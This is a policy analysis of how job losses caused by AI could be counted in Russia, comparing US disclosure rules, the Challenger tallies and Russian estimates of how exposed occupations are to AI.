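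A survey looks like the best first step for measuring the size of the problem. Rosstat could test a definition on a few thousand firms and learn whether they can answer the question before the government required every employer in the country to do so. If the survey showed that AI accounted for a noticeable share of departures, the case for a permanent code in the employment records would be much stronger. In the meantime, Rosstat could use figures it already collects on the return to publish dismissals by agreement alongside staff reductions for each industry and region.

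## Whether employers' answers can measure jobs lost to AI

Whichever form the count takes, someone at the company has to say why a job disappeared. This attribution is difficult even for an honest employer, because job cuts often have several causes.

A hypothetical bank has 100 support agents. High interest rates reduce lending, so customers send 10% fewer queries. The bank also installs a chatbot that handles 20% of the remaining queries. It now needs 72 agents and cuts 28 posts. Without the chatbot it would have needed 90 agents, so the true effect of AI is 18 posts. With the chatbot but no fall in demand, it would have needed 80, so the fall in demand accounts for 8 posts. These effects add up to 26 posts, and either cause alone would have removed the other two.

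A manager filling in a form could defend answering 18, 20 if the question is how many jobs the chatbot would have removed by itself, or 28 if it is whether AI played any part in the cut. Only 18 fits the definition of an AI-caused dismissal as one that would not have happened if the bank had not adopted AI. It is also the hardest to know, because it depends on what the bank would have done without a chatbot. Managers might have kept some surplus agents, hoping lending would recover, in which case AI caused more than 18 dismissals. Alternatively, a reorganisation planned for the following year might have removed half the posts anyway, in which case AI only brought those cuts forward.

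The definition also gives odd results in borderline cases. If the bank dismisses ten branch staff to pay for its AI system, those dismissals count, although no software does their work. If a translation agency dismisses ten people because its clients now use a free chatbot, those dismissals don't count, because the agency never adopted AI.

Posts can also disappear without a dismissal. When an agent leaves and the bank does not replace them, the personnel department can at least say why the post is empty. Hiring that never happens leaves much less evidence. If a bank would have grown from 100 agents to 120 but stays at 100 because of the chatbot, it has lost 20 posts to AI, yet it may never have written down a plan to create them. People looking for their first job probably bear most of this kind of loss.

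### A simple model of the count

A short formula separates the things that can go wrong:

recorded count = D × s × r + F

- D is the number of posts lost to AI by any route, including posts left unfilled.
- s is the share of D that passes through a dismissal ground that the form covers.
- r is the share of those cases that employers report as caused by AI.
- F is the number of cuts that employers wrongly blame on AI.

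If the form covers only staff reductions, s could easily be about 0.25, as it was for the invented company that cut 60 support posts but made only 15 people redundant. The first two rows of the table use that value.

| | D | s | r | F | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many posts lost, few reported | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 300 | 800 |
| Fewer posts lost, all reported | 2,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 300 | 800 |
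| No posts lost to AI | 0 | – | – | 800 | 800 |

In the first row, 2,500 of the 10,000 lost posts end in a staff reduction, and employers report 500 of them. In the second row, 500 of the 2,000 do, and employers report all 500. With 300 false reports added, the total is 800 in both rows. So a reader who sees 800 in a Rosstat bulletin cannot tell whether AI removed 10,000 posts, 2,000 or none.

The third row also means that the count is not a safe minimum. It is a minimum only if F is small, and the count does not show how large F is.

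Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Suppose D stays at 10,000 but r rises from 0.2 to 0.4 because employers become more comfortable naming AI. The count rises by more than 60%, from 800 to 1,300, although AI is removing as many posts as before.

This is a simplification, because s and r differ between employers and one big company could shift the total by itself. D also doesn't subtract the jobs that AI creates.

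### New York's checkbox

New York State has come closest to testing such a question. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2025 as a way to get real data on how technology affects workers, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. That March, the state's labour department added the question to the WARN notices (named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act) that employers file before a mass layoff.

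New York's rule applies to companies with 50 or more employees, and to layoffs of at least 25 workers or a third of the workforce at one site, according to *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) by SHRM, an American association of personnel managers. Employers must file notice at least 90 days before the layoffs and tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to them, according to HR Grapevine's *New York now requires companies to disclose AI-driven layoffs* (2025). Employers that tick the box must then name the technology.

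Because AI need only have "contributed" to the dismissals, the bank with the chatbot would have to tick the box even if falling demand had caused most of its cuts.

The National Law Review found that more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in a little over a year, and none named AI or automation. The notices covered nearly 28,300 workers, according to an unsigned summary, *New York Requires Companies to Disclose AI Role in Mass Layoffs*. Newsweek reporter Giella (2026) repeated the finding on 3 December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, but gave no newer number of notices.

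A count of zero means that F was zero and that D, s or r was zero or close to it. D was probably not zero, since many companies were announcing at the time that AI had taken over work in customer service, sales and accounting. A low s could explain part of the result, because the notices don't cover companies that shrink by not replacing people or that cut a few posts at a time. But more than 160 companies did file, and it would be surprising if automation had contributed to none of their layoffs, so r was probably zero or close to it.

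Telling the state that software is replacing people can damage a company's reputation, which gives employers a reason not to tick the AI box on New York's layoff notices. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a digest of a WIRED article, notes this risk. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells software for managing layoffs, made the same point in a Bloomberg interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The form gives employers another reason to leave the box empty, since a company that does so has nothing more to explain.

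Some employers may also have answered honestly. Companies can take decades to reorganise fully around a new technology, according to Briefly, so a manager may see no link between this year's layoff and software the company bought two years ago. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and on whether the answer is mandatory.

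Rosstat would have one advantage over New York, because the law on official statistics forbids it to publish a single organisation's answers. New York's mass-layoff notices are public, so outsiders could count the ticked boxes. An employer that fears bad publicity therefore has less reason to hide AI's role from Rosstat. It might still worry about how other officials would use the information, especially while Russian scholars are proposing that companies that automate heavily pay into a retraining fund.

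### The Challenger tally

American employers name AI much more readily in public announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

The totals in the table come from the *Challenger Report* that Blumenfeld (2026) published for the firm on 3 December, and the AI figures are those Giella reported. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

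| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All reasons except AI | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI as a share of the total | 4.7% | 20.6% |

The number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI rose by 160%. AI's share of all cuts exaggerates this increase because cuts for other reasons halved. That fall alone would have roughly doubled AI's share, to 9%.

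The tally also counts planned job cuts rather than actual departures. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The tally includes such a plan in the month it is announced, although most of the jobs will exist for years and some will probably be cut through retirements and resignations.

A single plan of that size can dominate a month. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, which was 28% of the total and more than 16 times the October figure. The article attributes Procter & Gamble's reduction to automation. The company has its headquarters in Ohio, where employers announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Its plan may therefore account for more than half of the month's AI figure, which rose too sharply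 to be explained only by AI getting better at replacing people.

Market and economic conditions were still the most common reason given that month, at one-third of all cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The firm's Andy Challenger said that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies. That could mean that AI use is spreading to more industries, or only that more employers are using it to explain layoffs.

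Challenger's tally covers only a small part of US layoffs, partly because small companies rarely announce their layoffs. In recent years the US government's survey of employers has usually recorded more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month, about twenty times the 75,321 cuts in Challenger's November total.

Comparing the tally with New York's notices suggests that employers answer differently depending on who will read the answer. Employers attributed none of the 28,300 layoffs in New York's notices to AI. They would have attributed about 1,300 to it if its share had matched its 4.7% share of the announcements in 2025. The comparison is rough, since the periods overlap only in part and New York's mix of industries differs from the country's, but these differences can't easily explain so large a gap. A company announcing job cuts speaks partly to investors, who may be pleased to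 hear that automation will lower its costs, but it gains nothing by telling a state labour department the same thing.

### When employers blame AI for other cuts

The same incentive can lead companies to cite AI for job cuts when it had little to do with the decision. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, can present its cuts as a sign of progress. Such cuts are F in the model, and they could make up a large part of the Challenger figure.

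Employers' answers may be able to measure jobs lost to AI if they are specific. Human Resources Director, a trade magazine for personnel managers, reported in October that the labour data did not bear out the number of cuts that employers had blamed on AI (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Challenger and Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, told the magazine that a company's plan needs to name the work that AI changes. This is a useful test because it rules out statements such as "We are becoming an AI-first company" and accepts ones that somebody can check, such as "the system now answers password queries, which took up 30 agents".

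Passing the test does not prove that AI took the jobs. An outsider would also want to know whether the system was working before the cuts, whether the company later refilled the posts or sent the work to a contractor, and whether revenue was falling at the time. A company that cuts 500 posts because it expects to build an AI system may be sincere in citing AI as the reason. If the system fails and the company hires people again, it will have dismissed workers even though AI never did their work.

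None of this supports setting F equal to the whole count. CFi.CN reports, in a summary of recent research, that large companies that adopt AI have relatively high layoff rates and that the effect falls more on people early in their careers, although AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. Companies that adopt AI may be better run or more troubled than others, so this doesn't settle the cause either, but it makes a purely public-relations explanation less likely.

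No one knows how large F would be in Russia. Employers would get no publicity from naming AI on a confidential form, so the main American motive would be absent. But a Russian employer that relies on Article 74 of the Labour Code to change contract terms has a legal reason to name AI, even if it only wants to save money. If it named AI in the notice to the worker, it would presumably do the same on a form for Rosstat. These cases would inflate the count only if the new line covered all departures, since employers do not normally record them as staff reductions.

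### The Senate bill and other US rules

American legislators have mostly responded by asking employers for more detail than a ticked box. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 5 November 2025. In the announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Warner said that "good policy starts with good data", which is more or less Kuzmina's argument for a Russian count.

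Listed companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to report four numbers to the Department of Labor:

- people they laid off because AI replaced or automated their functions
- people they hired because of AI
- posts that were occupied in the previous quarter and that they have decided not to fill because of AI
- people they are retraining because of AI

In each case the link to AI has to be "substantial". The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end, and the department would analyse the net effect twice a year. The department would have 180 days from the law's enactment to decide which unlisted companies must report. It could add the questions to an existing survey so that employers don't have to fill in a new form.

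The third number is the most interesting one for Russia because it raises s. At the invented company, it would include the 10 posts that employees resigned from and the company chose not to refill. However, a post cut through a layoff was usually also occupied in the previous quarter, and the company has decided not to fill it. On a literal reading, that post belongs under both the first and third numbers, so adding them would count it twice.

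The bill does not define "substantially due". The bank that cut 28 posts could report all 28 if it considered AI the larger cause. It could also report 18, or perhaps zero if its lawyers considered the fall in demand decisive. The bill also contains no penalty for companies that report nothing or report falsely.

The Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* has not got far. The last action listed by wtfvote.us (2025), a site that follows bills in Congress, is its referral to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day it was introduced. Giella reports that three members of the House introduced a version there in June 2026. The draft from the Office of Rep. Horsford (2026) repeats the Senate bill's wording on unfilled posts and retraining.

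New York's legislature went further in its 2026 session and passed the AI Labor Information Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the labor law*, 2026). It would require companies with more than 50 employees, and all listed companies doing business in the state, to estimate each year how many people AI had displaced or left with shorter hours, how many it had led them to hire, and how many posts they had decided not to refill. On 27 August the bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature, according to a press release by its sponsor, Michelle Hinchey (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed it since.

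California has stayed closer to the original checkbox. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September, along with other laws meant to protect workers from AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI* (2026). Employers must say in mass-layoff notices when AI or other automated technology caused the layoff. The law leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, the law firm Littler explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter. Connecticut has had a similar disclosure rule since October 2026, according to Giella.

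| Rule | AI's required role | Unfilled posts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York checkbox | "Contributed" | No | In force since March 2025 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | "In full or in part" | Yes | Passed in 2026, unsigned in late August |
| California SB 951 | Caused the layoff | No | Signed, in force from July 2027 |
| Warner–Hawley bill | "Substantially due" | Yes | In committee |

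The same bank could answer each of the four wordings differently. Rosstat would also have to choose a wording, and would find it hard to compare its results with answers to any of these four.

Warner has also backed a way of collecting data that wouldn't require anyone to say why a worker left. The *Workforce Transparency Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) outlines a bill under which companies could voluntarily send the Labor Department aggregated data on which tasks people use AI for, where, and how this changes. But the data would show only how people use AI. If a bank's staff used a chatbot all day, for example, the data wouldn't show whether the bank had dismissed half of its agents or none.

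### Whether a flawed count is still useful

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reviewed six bills in Congress, including the Warner–Hawley bill and the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (AGORA, 2025), which aims to improve forecasts of AI's effect on work. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* leaves open whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Experience so far gives little reason for optimism that they can, though a count that gets the total wrong can still be useful for other purposes.

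One is the trend. If employers reported a fifth of the relevant cuts every year, a doubling of the count (after subtracting F) would mean that AI-caused cuts had doubled too, even though the count itself was far too low. But r, the share reported, is least likely to be stable in the first few years, while employers are learning what the question means and watching how officials use the answers. Newspapers would probably still treat those first results as the start of a trend.

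Comparisons between industries are reliable only if s and r are similar across them, which is doubtful in Russia. In information and communications, an unusually large share of departing workers leave by agreement or for "other reasons", so a count limited to staff reductions would tend to miss more of the losses in the industry where people most expect them. Comparing the same industry across regions, or large banks with each other, would be safer.

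A legal duty to answer has some value of its own. Russian employers currently don't have to say anything about AI. If they did, a company that told its shareholders about savings from AI and told Rosstat that AI had eliminated no jobs would have given conflicting accounts, which Rosstat could ask it to explain. Some employers would also answer honestly simply because they were asked. Even a few hundred honest answers would show which occupations are affected first, although companies willing to admit to AI cuts may not be typical.

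Hinchey makes a similar case for the New York act, arguing that the state should have a recurring dataset on AI's effects by industry and region before the disruption comes. Later improvements to a series that begins in 2028 would not supply figures for 2026.

The strongest argument against asking employers is that a figure like New York's zero could be misused in a political debate. An official who wanted to play down the problem could cite it, accurately, as the result of a mandatory state filing. Without the checkbox, the honest answer would have been that nobody knows how many jobs were lost to AI. A low Russian count would be just as easy to misuse, and officials who already say that Russians should not expect mass job cuts would have reason to quote it. A high count could also mislead if employers blamed AI for dismissals caused by a recession.

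A count of job losses may also miss AI's biggest effect on work. Experts expect the biggest change to be in the tasks people do at work, not in mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). A count of dismissals leaves out workers who keep their jobs, even if their work changes completely.

On its own, a yes-or-no question about staff reductions does not seem worth adding, because it would probably produce a small number that people would overinterpret. A count of all departures, with an estimate of how much employers leave out, seems much more defensible.

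### Audits, penalties and linked data

Audits could supply part of that estimate. Suppose the first two rows of the model's table each describe a quarter in which Russian employers made 38,900 people redundant, as they did in early 2026. In both rows, employers blame AI for 800 of the cuts and give other reasons for the remaining 38,100. Auditors check the 800 and find that 300 had nothing to do with AI, which gives them F.

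The auditors then take a random 1,000 of the other 38,100. If D is 10,000, employers have left out 2,000 AI-caused cuts, so the auditors should find about 52 in their sample. If D is 2,000, employers have reported every AI-caused cut, so the auditors should find none. An audit can therefore distinguish the two cases even though the published count is the same in both.

The audit would have to be careful. If the auditors wrongly attributed just 2% of the cuts they examined to AI, they would find 20 cases in the second situation, which scales up to about 760 cuts wrongly attributed to AI. They would also learn nothing about s, because people who resigned or left by agreement are not among the 38,900. To include them, the auditors would need to sample all departures, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

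Rosstat staff should probably do this work, through follow-up interviews and under the usual confidentiality. Labour inspectors have more power to demand documents, such as the order that changed the staffing table, but fewer employers would report AI as a cause of dismissals if they thought their answers to Rosstat could lead to an inspection.

Fining companies that don't report solves only a small part of the problem. The New York act would give a company 90 days to correct a failure to report, then fine it up to $500 for each day the failure continues. That should get companies to report, but it would do little to make the reports accurate, because a company that files an estimate of zero has complied unless someone shows otherwise. Another bill in the New York State Senate has harsher penalties for employers that fail to give the required notice, including up to 60 days of back pay for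 each affected worker, fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations and a public register of offenders.

Heavy fines for wrong answers would be hard to apply fairly because the right answer depends on what the company would have done without AI. If companies risked a fine only for failing to mention AI, they could avoid it by mentioning AI every time, and F would rise.

Asking employers for facts that somebody can check would help more. A form could ask whether an AI system took over any of the abolished post's tasks in the year before the cut, which system it was, and whether anyone else now does the rest of the work. Personnel staff could answer without guessing what would have happened if the company had never bought the software. Statisticians would then decide which combinations of answers to count as AI-caused, and could change the definition later without going back to employers.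 A bill in New York's senate would partly do this. It would have employers report the percentage of affected positions and briefly describe the technology, and would set up a two-year pilot to test whether the reporting works, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The bill went to the labour committee in January 2026.

Linked data avoid relying on the employer's opinion. Rosstat's existing forms would allow it to compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. Suppose the companies using AI had 500,000 staff in total and their workforce shrank by 3%, while that of the comparison group grew by 1%. The difference of 4 percentage points suggests that the companies using AI have about 20,000 fewer posts than they would have had without it. This estimate includes unfilled vacancies and hiring that never occurred, which questions about dismissals cannot capture,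 and it does not depend on r or F.

One weakness of the estimate is that it is net of any jobs AI created at the same companies. It would be too low if adopters took customers from the comparison group, because that would narrow the gap between the two, and too high if adopters were already losing business for other reasons.

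## What is known about AI and jobs in Russia without such a count

Larisa Smirnykh has compared Russian firms that use AI with firms that do not, but her data come from 2022 and 2023. Most current figures are estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI, not counts of jobs lost, and they range from less than 1% of Russian jobs to more than half. Much of that range exists because researchers measured different things, not because they disagree about what AI can do.

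### How researchers estimate exposure

Researchers break each occupation into tasks and score each task by how much of it AI could do. They combine those scores into one score for the occupation, then use employment data to see how many people work in it.

Suppose a support agent has four tasks that take equal time, and a researcher scores how much of each task AI can do on a scale from 0 to 1. Answering routine questions gets 0.9, logging calls 0.8, handling complaints 0.4 and training new colleagues 0.1, so the occupation averages 0.55. If 100,000 people do this job, the researcher could report 100,000 exposed workers, because the occupation scores above 0.5. The researcher could just as accurately report that AI can do the work of 55,000 people, or that it can't fully replace anyone, because agents would still have to train colleagues.

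None of these figures is a forecast. If AI makes customer support cheaper, a company might offer it around the clock and need more people to handle complaints.

### Kapelyushnikov's estimate

The most detailed Russian estimate is Rostislav Kapelyushnikov's *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* (2026), a working paper from the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. Kapelyushnikov took his scores from a 2025 International Labour Organization (ILO) study by Gmyrek and colleagues instead of scoring Russian jobs himself.

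The ILO team started from a Polish classification with about 2,500 occupations and 30,000 tasks. It asked more than 1,600 workers how far AI could do the tasks in their jobs, asked experts the same questions, and used the AI models GPT-4o and Gemini to reconcile the answers. It then condensed the results into scores for 423 occupations in the international classification. Russia's classification follows the international one closely, so Kapelyushnikov could give each Russian occupation its ILO score.

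He used Rosstat's 2019 labour force survey to find out how many people work in each occupation. He could not use a newer survey because independent researchers have not had access to such detailed data since the early 2020s. Rosstat could improve every estimate of this kind by releasing these data again, without asking employers any new questions.

The average score for all Russian workers is 0.30. Kapelyushnikov also sorts jobs into six categories by the occupation's average score and how much the scores of its tasks vary. About 0.8% of jobs have very high exposure, 11.2% considerable, 6.5% moderate, 12.8% low, 19.7% minimal and 49% none. In the table, "high" combines the top two categories and "notable" the top four.

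| Occupational group | Share of workers, 2019 | Average score | High exposure | Notable exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.9% | 0.53 | 74.6% | 93.8% |
| Professionals | 25.0% | 0.39 | 32.4% | 40.0% |
| Managers | 6.1% | 0.38 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Mid-level specialists | 13.9% | 0.36 | 12.6% | 42.0% |
| Service and sales workers | 15.7% | 0.28 | 0.1% | 47.1% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 12.9% | 0.22 | 0% | 27.9% |
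| Skilled manual workers | 13.4% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Unskilled workers | 7.8% | 0.16 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Skilled farm workers | 2.4% | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| All workers | 100% | 0.30 | 12.0% | 31.3% |

Professionals hold about two-thirds of the jobs highly exposed to AI and clerks less than a fifth, based on multiplying each group's size by the share of its jobs that are highly exposed. Many of these professionals work in IT or in business and administration. Kapelyushnikov names office clerks as AI's main target and stresses how few of them there are, which is right about the risk to an individual clerk but misleading about where the exposed jobs are. A retraining programme that focused on clerks would miss most of the people in highly exposed jobs.

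Exposure varies just as widely between industries. About 70% of jobs in finance and insurance have high exposure, compared with 49% in information and communications, 21% in public administration, and less than 5% in education and construction.

Kapelyushnikov thinks AI might completely automate only the 0.8% of jobs with very high exposure, and that even this figure is probably an overestimate. For the rest, he expects employers to rearrange tasks within occupations that continue to exist. He calls fears of extremely high technological unemployment "unfounded alarmism".

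He also argues that the government should target any support at particular occupations rather than groups such as women or the young. Women are more than twice as likely as men to hold a highly exposed job (16.8% against 7.4%), and people in their twenties are about twice as likely as people in their fifties. But the differences by sex and age nearly disappear when he controls for occupation and industry in a regression with almost 500,000 observations.

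That argument is weaker for young people than it looks. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so a trainee programmer and one with twenty years' experience count as equally exposed. If AI mainly replaces the work that firms give to beginners, this method cannot detect it.

Kapelyushnikov describes his figures as a ceiling because they assume every employer adopts AI at once. Costs, regulation and a lack of skills will slow adoption, which gives workers time to adjust. He also says AI could improve enough to make the effects far more dramatic, but considers that impossible to measure. This caveat deserves more weight than he gives it. The ILO team used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the ceiling applies to the AI of that time. AI models have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own.

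The age of the employment data matters less. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of professionals rose from 25.0% to 28.1% and that of clerks from 2.9% to 3.6%, while most manual groups shrank. Kapelyushnikov calculates that this raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.34. Applying his group averages to his 2025 shares gives a rise of less than 0.01, so the 0.34 may be an error. The results change little either way.

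### The Sberbank study

Sberbank (Russia's largest bank) and the Labour Ministry's Institute of Labour published a much higher estimate in late November. They concluded that AI affects 51% of workers and could fully replace 13%, Коммерсантъ reported.

Their analysts collected the descriptions of 19 million job vacancies in 436 occupations and extracted 45,500 typical tasks. They modelled the result on O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. They then put every task into one of three classes:

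- Tasks that follow set rules, which they assume AI can do without a person.
- Tasks that require decisions, which they assume a person will do faster with AI.
- Physical tasks, which they assume AI does not change.

They classified whole occupations in a similar way. The replaceable group covers 39 occupations and 9.4 million workers, including sales staff, accountants and executive assistants. Another 27.9 million people in 186 occupations, including managers, engineers, teachers and doctors, would have to reorganise their work around AI. They classed the remaining 36.3 million, such as guards, drivers and labourers, as unaffected by AI.

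"Fully replace" seems too strong for the first group. Коммерсантъ gives sales staff as an example of a job with mixed tasks. AI can take over the till and the stock records and help with advice to customers, but somebody still has to put the goods on the shelves. A shop might therefore need fewer sales staff, but it would still need some. Only about one occupation in ten has more than 90% of its tasks in a single class, so most of the 39 occupations probably include work that the analysts do not expect AI to do.

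Vacancy descriptions are also an imperfect record of what people do at work. Employers write them to attract applicants and may leave out dull or informal parts of the job. The assumption about physical tasks could err in the other direction, since it excludes robots and self-driving vehicles.

Adopting AI would free up 27% of the country's wage bill, or about 25 trillion of 91 trillion roubles a year, according to the study as reported in Meduza's *AI could replace 13% of Russian workers, according to Sberbank study* (2026). Most of that saving could not come from dismissing replaceable workers. Jobs paying 62,000 to 75,000 roubles a month are the easiest to automate, and if all 9.4 million replaceable workers earned 75,000 roubles a month, their combined pay would be about 8.5 trillion roubles a year. The other two-thirds of the saving would have to come from people who keep their jobs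 and get more done. Employers would turn the extra output into lower wage costs only if they then hired fewer people or cut staff elsewhere.

In the same week, Sberbank said at the AI Journey forum that office staff could delegate 57.2% of their working time to AI, according to Прайм's *ИИ можно делегировать 57,2% совокупного рабочего времени офисных сотрудников* (2026). This is a share of hours, so it does not mean that a company could do without 57% of its office staff. Sberbank develops its own AI models and has a commercial interest in showing how much work they can take over.

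### Why one institute has two figures

In mid-May, six months before the study with Sberbank, the Institute of Labour told a meeting at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, that about 7.5% of workers could lose their current jobs to AI. The institute based the figure on its survey of companies that already use AI, in which it estimated how likely their staff were to be replaced. According to Российская газета, the estimated risk was 82% for clerks, 64% for mid-level specialists, 60% for professionals, 58% for managers, 57% for machine operators and 37% for unskilled workers.

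The national figure of 7.5% is far lower than the risk for any occupational group, presumably because most companies do not use AI. The average risk, weighted by the size of each group, is about 55%. That would give 7.5% nationally if companies with AI employed roughly one worker in seven. The institute put these companies' share of the economy at only 5–6%, but they could well be larger than average. This calculation is a reconstruction, and the institute may have reached its figure in another way.

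The same institute reported 7.5% in May and 13% in November because it had asked two different questions. In May it started with companies that had adopted AI and considered what might soon happen to jobs. In November it worked with Sberbank to assess what AI could technically do in every occupation, whether or not employers had bought it. The increase does not mean that the threat to jobs nearly doubled in six months.

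The regional results from May vary surprisingly little, from 7% in Chechnya to 8.06% in the Amur region, with Moscow at 7.87%. Moscow has far more office workers than most regions, so an estimate that depended heavily on occupation should show a wider spread. Differences this small would be of very little help in deciding where to put retraining centres.

The institute declined to give the number of people who would lose their jobs, saying it did not want to spread panic. Of the about 75 million people in work, 7.5% is about 5.6 million.

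### The Gaidar Institute's list and the unions' figures

In *The impact of artificial intelligence and automation*, the Gaidar Institute, an economic research organisation in Moscow, identified about 50 occupations under pressure from both conventional automation and AI, including translators, journalists, designers, marketers and app developers. Converting this into a number of jobs would require knowing how many people work in each occupation. The list could also omit occupations that AI threatens, because it includes only those that also have a high potential for conventional automation.

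Infox.ru reported Kuzmina's estimates that AI could fully displace about 1% of jobs and that partial automation could affect about 30% of workers. These look like rounded versions of Kapelyushnikov's results, 0.8% and 31.3%. Kuzmina also said that 51% of Russian companies see no need for AI, 30% find it too expensive and 14% lack qualified staff. The same three percentages appear in HSE's summary of Smirnykh's research, where they show how often companies surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave each reason for not having adopted AI.

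If the numbers came from there, Kuzmina's estimate adds no independent support to Kapelyushnikov's. The figures on companies' attitudes would also be at least three years old, from a time when few Russian managers had tried a modern chatbot.

The table puts the estimates together.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapelyushnikov | Jobs with very high exposure | 0.8% |
| Kapelyushnikov | Jobs with high exposure | 12% |
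| Kapelyushnikov | Jobs with notable exposure | 31% |
| Kuzmina | Jobs AI could fully displace | About 1% |
| Kuzmina | Workers affected by partial automation | About 30% |
| Institute of Labour, May | Workers who could soon lose their current job | 7.5% |
| Sberbank and Institute of Labour | Workers in replaceable occupations | 13% |
| Sberbank and Institute of Labour | Workers in replaceable or changed occupations | 51% |
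| Gaidar Institute | Occupations under pressure from automation and AI | About 50 occupations |

Kapelyushnikov's 12% and Sberbank's 13% are close partly by accident, because they cover partly different workers. Sberbank's replaceable group includes sales staff, while Kapelyushnikov finds high exposure in only 0.1% of service and sales jobs. Both also leave about half of all workers untouched by AI, but Sberbank expects teachers to reorganise their work, while Kapelyushnikov finds no exposure in 69% of education jobs. The institute's May survey gives machine operators a 57% risk of replacement, while Kapelyushnikov's paper finds no high exposure among them.

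Researchers rate accountants and office clerks as vulnerable to AI under almost every method they use. Their ratings of sales staff, teachers and machine operators vary with the method, so planning retraining for these workers around any single estimate would be unwise.

### What happened at Russian firms in 2022 and 2023

Smirnykh studied what happened to staff numbers at Russian firms that adopted AI. Her laboratory at HSE surveyed almost 1,800 enterprises in seven industries, including mining, construction, retail and banking. About 29% of the enterprises used AI.

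On average, staff numbers at firms that had adopted AI fell by 0.79 percentage points compared with the previous year, but the effect depended on firm size.

| Size of firm | Estimated effect on staff numbers |
|---|---|
| Small, up to 100 staff | −1.26 percentage points |
| Medium | +2.96 percentage points |
| Large, more than 250 staff | −2.08 percentage points |

Under the estimate, a company with 1,000 staff would have about 21 fewer people. One with 200 would gain about six, and one with 50 would lose less than one on average.

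Smirnykh attributes the fall at large firms to reorganisation, mostly in mature industries such as manufacturing. Small firms worked mainly in trade, finance and business services, and labour made up 59% of their costs, which gave them a strong reason to save on staff. Medium-sized firms tended to be financially stable and have well-qualified employees, and their expansion created new work.

These explanations are plausible, but a pattern that changes direction twice as firms get bigger needs confirmation from another sample. Smirnykh allowed for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, which is a strength, but methods of this kind usually require a factor that influences adoption and has no other effect on staff numbers, and such factors are hard to find. The period was also unusual, because sanctions, mobilisation and the emigration of IT specialists affected Russian employers in 2022 and 2023,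 and may have affected firms with AI differently from the rest.

The bigger limitation is that most of the AI in these firms was probably older software, for example for recognising images or forecasting demand. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. The result is early evidence that adopting AI can reduce staff numbers in Russia, but it is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects staffing at a call centre in 2026.

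Smirnykh sees the fall as part of an adjustment period, after which employment may grow. She says there is no clear evidence yet that AI causes unemployment.

### Newer Russian data

No study seems to have repeated Smirnykh's comparison for the years when generative AI spread through Russian offices. The newer evidence is about pay, skills and vacancies.

The Gaidar Institute's researchers looked for an effect on wages using 2011 to 2024 data from a long-running household survey. In occupations that are easy to automate with conventional technology, wages grew more slowly or fell, and the effect was statistically significant outside Moscow and St Petersburg. The researchers found no such effect for AI.

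The institute infers from this that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. That may be true, but the wage data do not show it. The institute notes that it had few observations and that AI had only begun to spread by 2024. Wages can also stay steady while jobs disappear, especially if employers stop hiring beginners, because an occupation's average pay rises when it has fewer low-paid workers.

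In August, CNews's *ИИ меняет рынок труда* (2026) reported Sberbank research showing that demand for generative AI skills had grown fivefold in two years. In November, Коммерсантъ reported findings by the job site SuperJob that neural networks save office workers time but have not yet raised their pay. Both findings suggest that AI is now in everyday use, but neither shows whether employers respond to the time saved by taking on more work, letting staff finish earlier or leaving vacancies unfilled.

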